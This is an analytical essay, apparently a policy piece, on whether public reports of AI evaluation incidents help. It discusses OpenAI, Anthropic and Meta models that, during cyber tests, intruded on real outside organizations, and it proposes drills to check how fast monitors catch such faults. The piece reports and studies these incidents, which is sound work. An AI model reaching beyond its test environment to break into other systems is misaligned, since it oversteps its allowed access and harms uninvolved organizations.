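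Not everyone thinks disclosure was damaging. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first notice was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Reporting that a model can break into other companies also advertises the model's abilities. A wish for publicity may partly explain the tone of the first notice, but it fits the later reports badly. A company looking for good publicity would hardly have revealed that its staff saw the warning signs in May and let a run continue in June.

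### Does the scrutiny discourage candor?

The subpoenas may lead other companies to disclose less. Meta's case gives some support to this worry. Its model did much the same as Claude Opus 4.7, but Meta published no report, and the European cases reported so far concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive deciding whether to publish could easily conclude that silence protected Meta, though the reason may instead be that OpenAI's incident was by far the largest and Anthropic had several victims.

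OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and informed law enforcement. Anthropic's report is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because the organizations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, and it could probably have told them privately without publishing. It published anyway, after seeing nine days of hostile coverage of OpenAI. In September it added a fourth incident and a more damaging account of the first. By then it knew Congress was interested, but the European requests and American subpoenas were not yet public. It won't be clear whether companies will stay candid under formal investigation until one next has something to hide.

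There is also evidence that pressure produces better reports. OpenAI's first notice left out the early warnings, which the full report included. Forlini reported in July that OpenAI promised the full report while AI executives and journalists were asking for more information. OpenAI might have written a full report without the pressure, but that report might well have been shorter.

The subpoenas and requests also show that disclosure works in a basic sense, since regulators could ask precise questions only because the companies had published enough detail. The danger is that regulators will question only the companies that volunteered information. The AI Office could reduce this risk by sending the same questions to every developer that runs cyber evaluations or has used Irregular's environment, so that a company would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Regulators could also treat a prompt and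 complete report as a reason for a lower fine, and punish concealment more severely than the failure itself.

### What happened in other fields

Cloud companies have published incident reports for long enough to show that the planned fixes can limit later accidents, but are not always finished in time. Google credits the fixes from its disk-erasure postmortem with limiting a similar accident three years later. Cloudflare had a second large outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the one it had explained so quickly. It wrote afterwards that the improvements it had planned since November would have helped prevent the second outage, but that it had not finished making them.

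The Cloudflare case shows that a good explanation achieves little before the repairs are complete. It doesn't show that the November report failed, since two and a half weeks is a short time to rebuild part of a global network. The Google case is weak evidence that postmortems prevent repeat failures, because Google chose it to illustrate their value, and nobody knows how many thorough postmortems preceded repeat failures that Google did not write about. Google's postmortem was also internal at first, so its success is better evidence for careful investigation than for publication.

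Larger studies of disclosure in other fields are more reliable. Arora and colleagues found that software vendors fixed security flaws considerably faster once the flaws were public. The closest parallel to incident reporting may be the laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

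That effect is real but modest. Companies may have protected data better to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or people who received the letters may have closed accounts and watched their bank statements. The overall figure can't separate the two. Reports on AI evaluation failures would achieve less if most of the benefit of the breach laws came from customers protecting themselves, because a report on a break-in lets the affected company change its passwords but gives ordinary people very little to do.

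### What would count as proof

That study will be difficult to repeat for AI. The same few developers are subject to both California's and New York's reporting laws, so there is no comparison group of similar companies without such a law. The next best evidence would be records of when each developer and testing firm searched its transcripts, what prompted each search and what it found, including searches that found nothing. If the records showed a cluster of searches soon after each new report, that would be convincing evidence that the reports had influenced developers and testing firms.

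Showing that tests have become safer is harder still, because serious failures are rare. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and runs were independent, a developer that had changed nothing would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without an incident. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs, and more would be needed if the original rate was lower. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before each release, so a developer that published its counts could provide this evidence within a few rounds of testing.

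Drills would give an answer sooner. An outside team could plant a harmless fault in a test environment, such as a connection to a simulated company that appears to be real, without telling the staff who monitor the runs. The team would then measure how long the staff took to notice the fault, stop the run and inform the supposed victim. OpenAI could use such a drill to show whether it meets its 30-minute limits when nobody has adjusted the monitor to find the fault. If the team repeated the drill every few months and published the times, outsiders could track improvement without waiting for another break-in.
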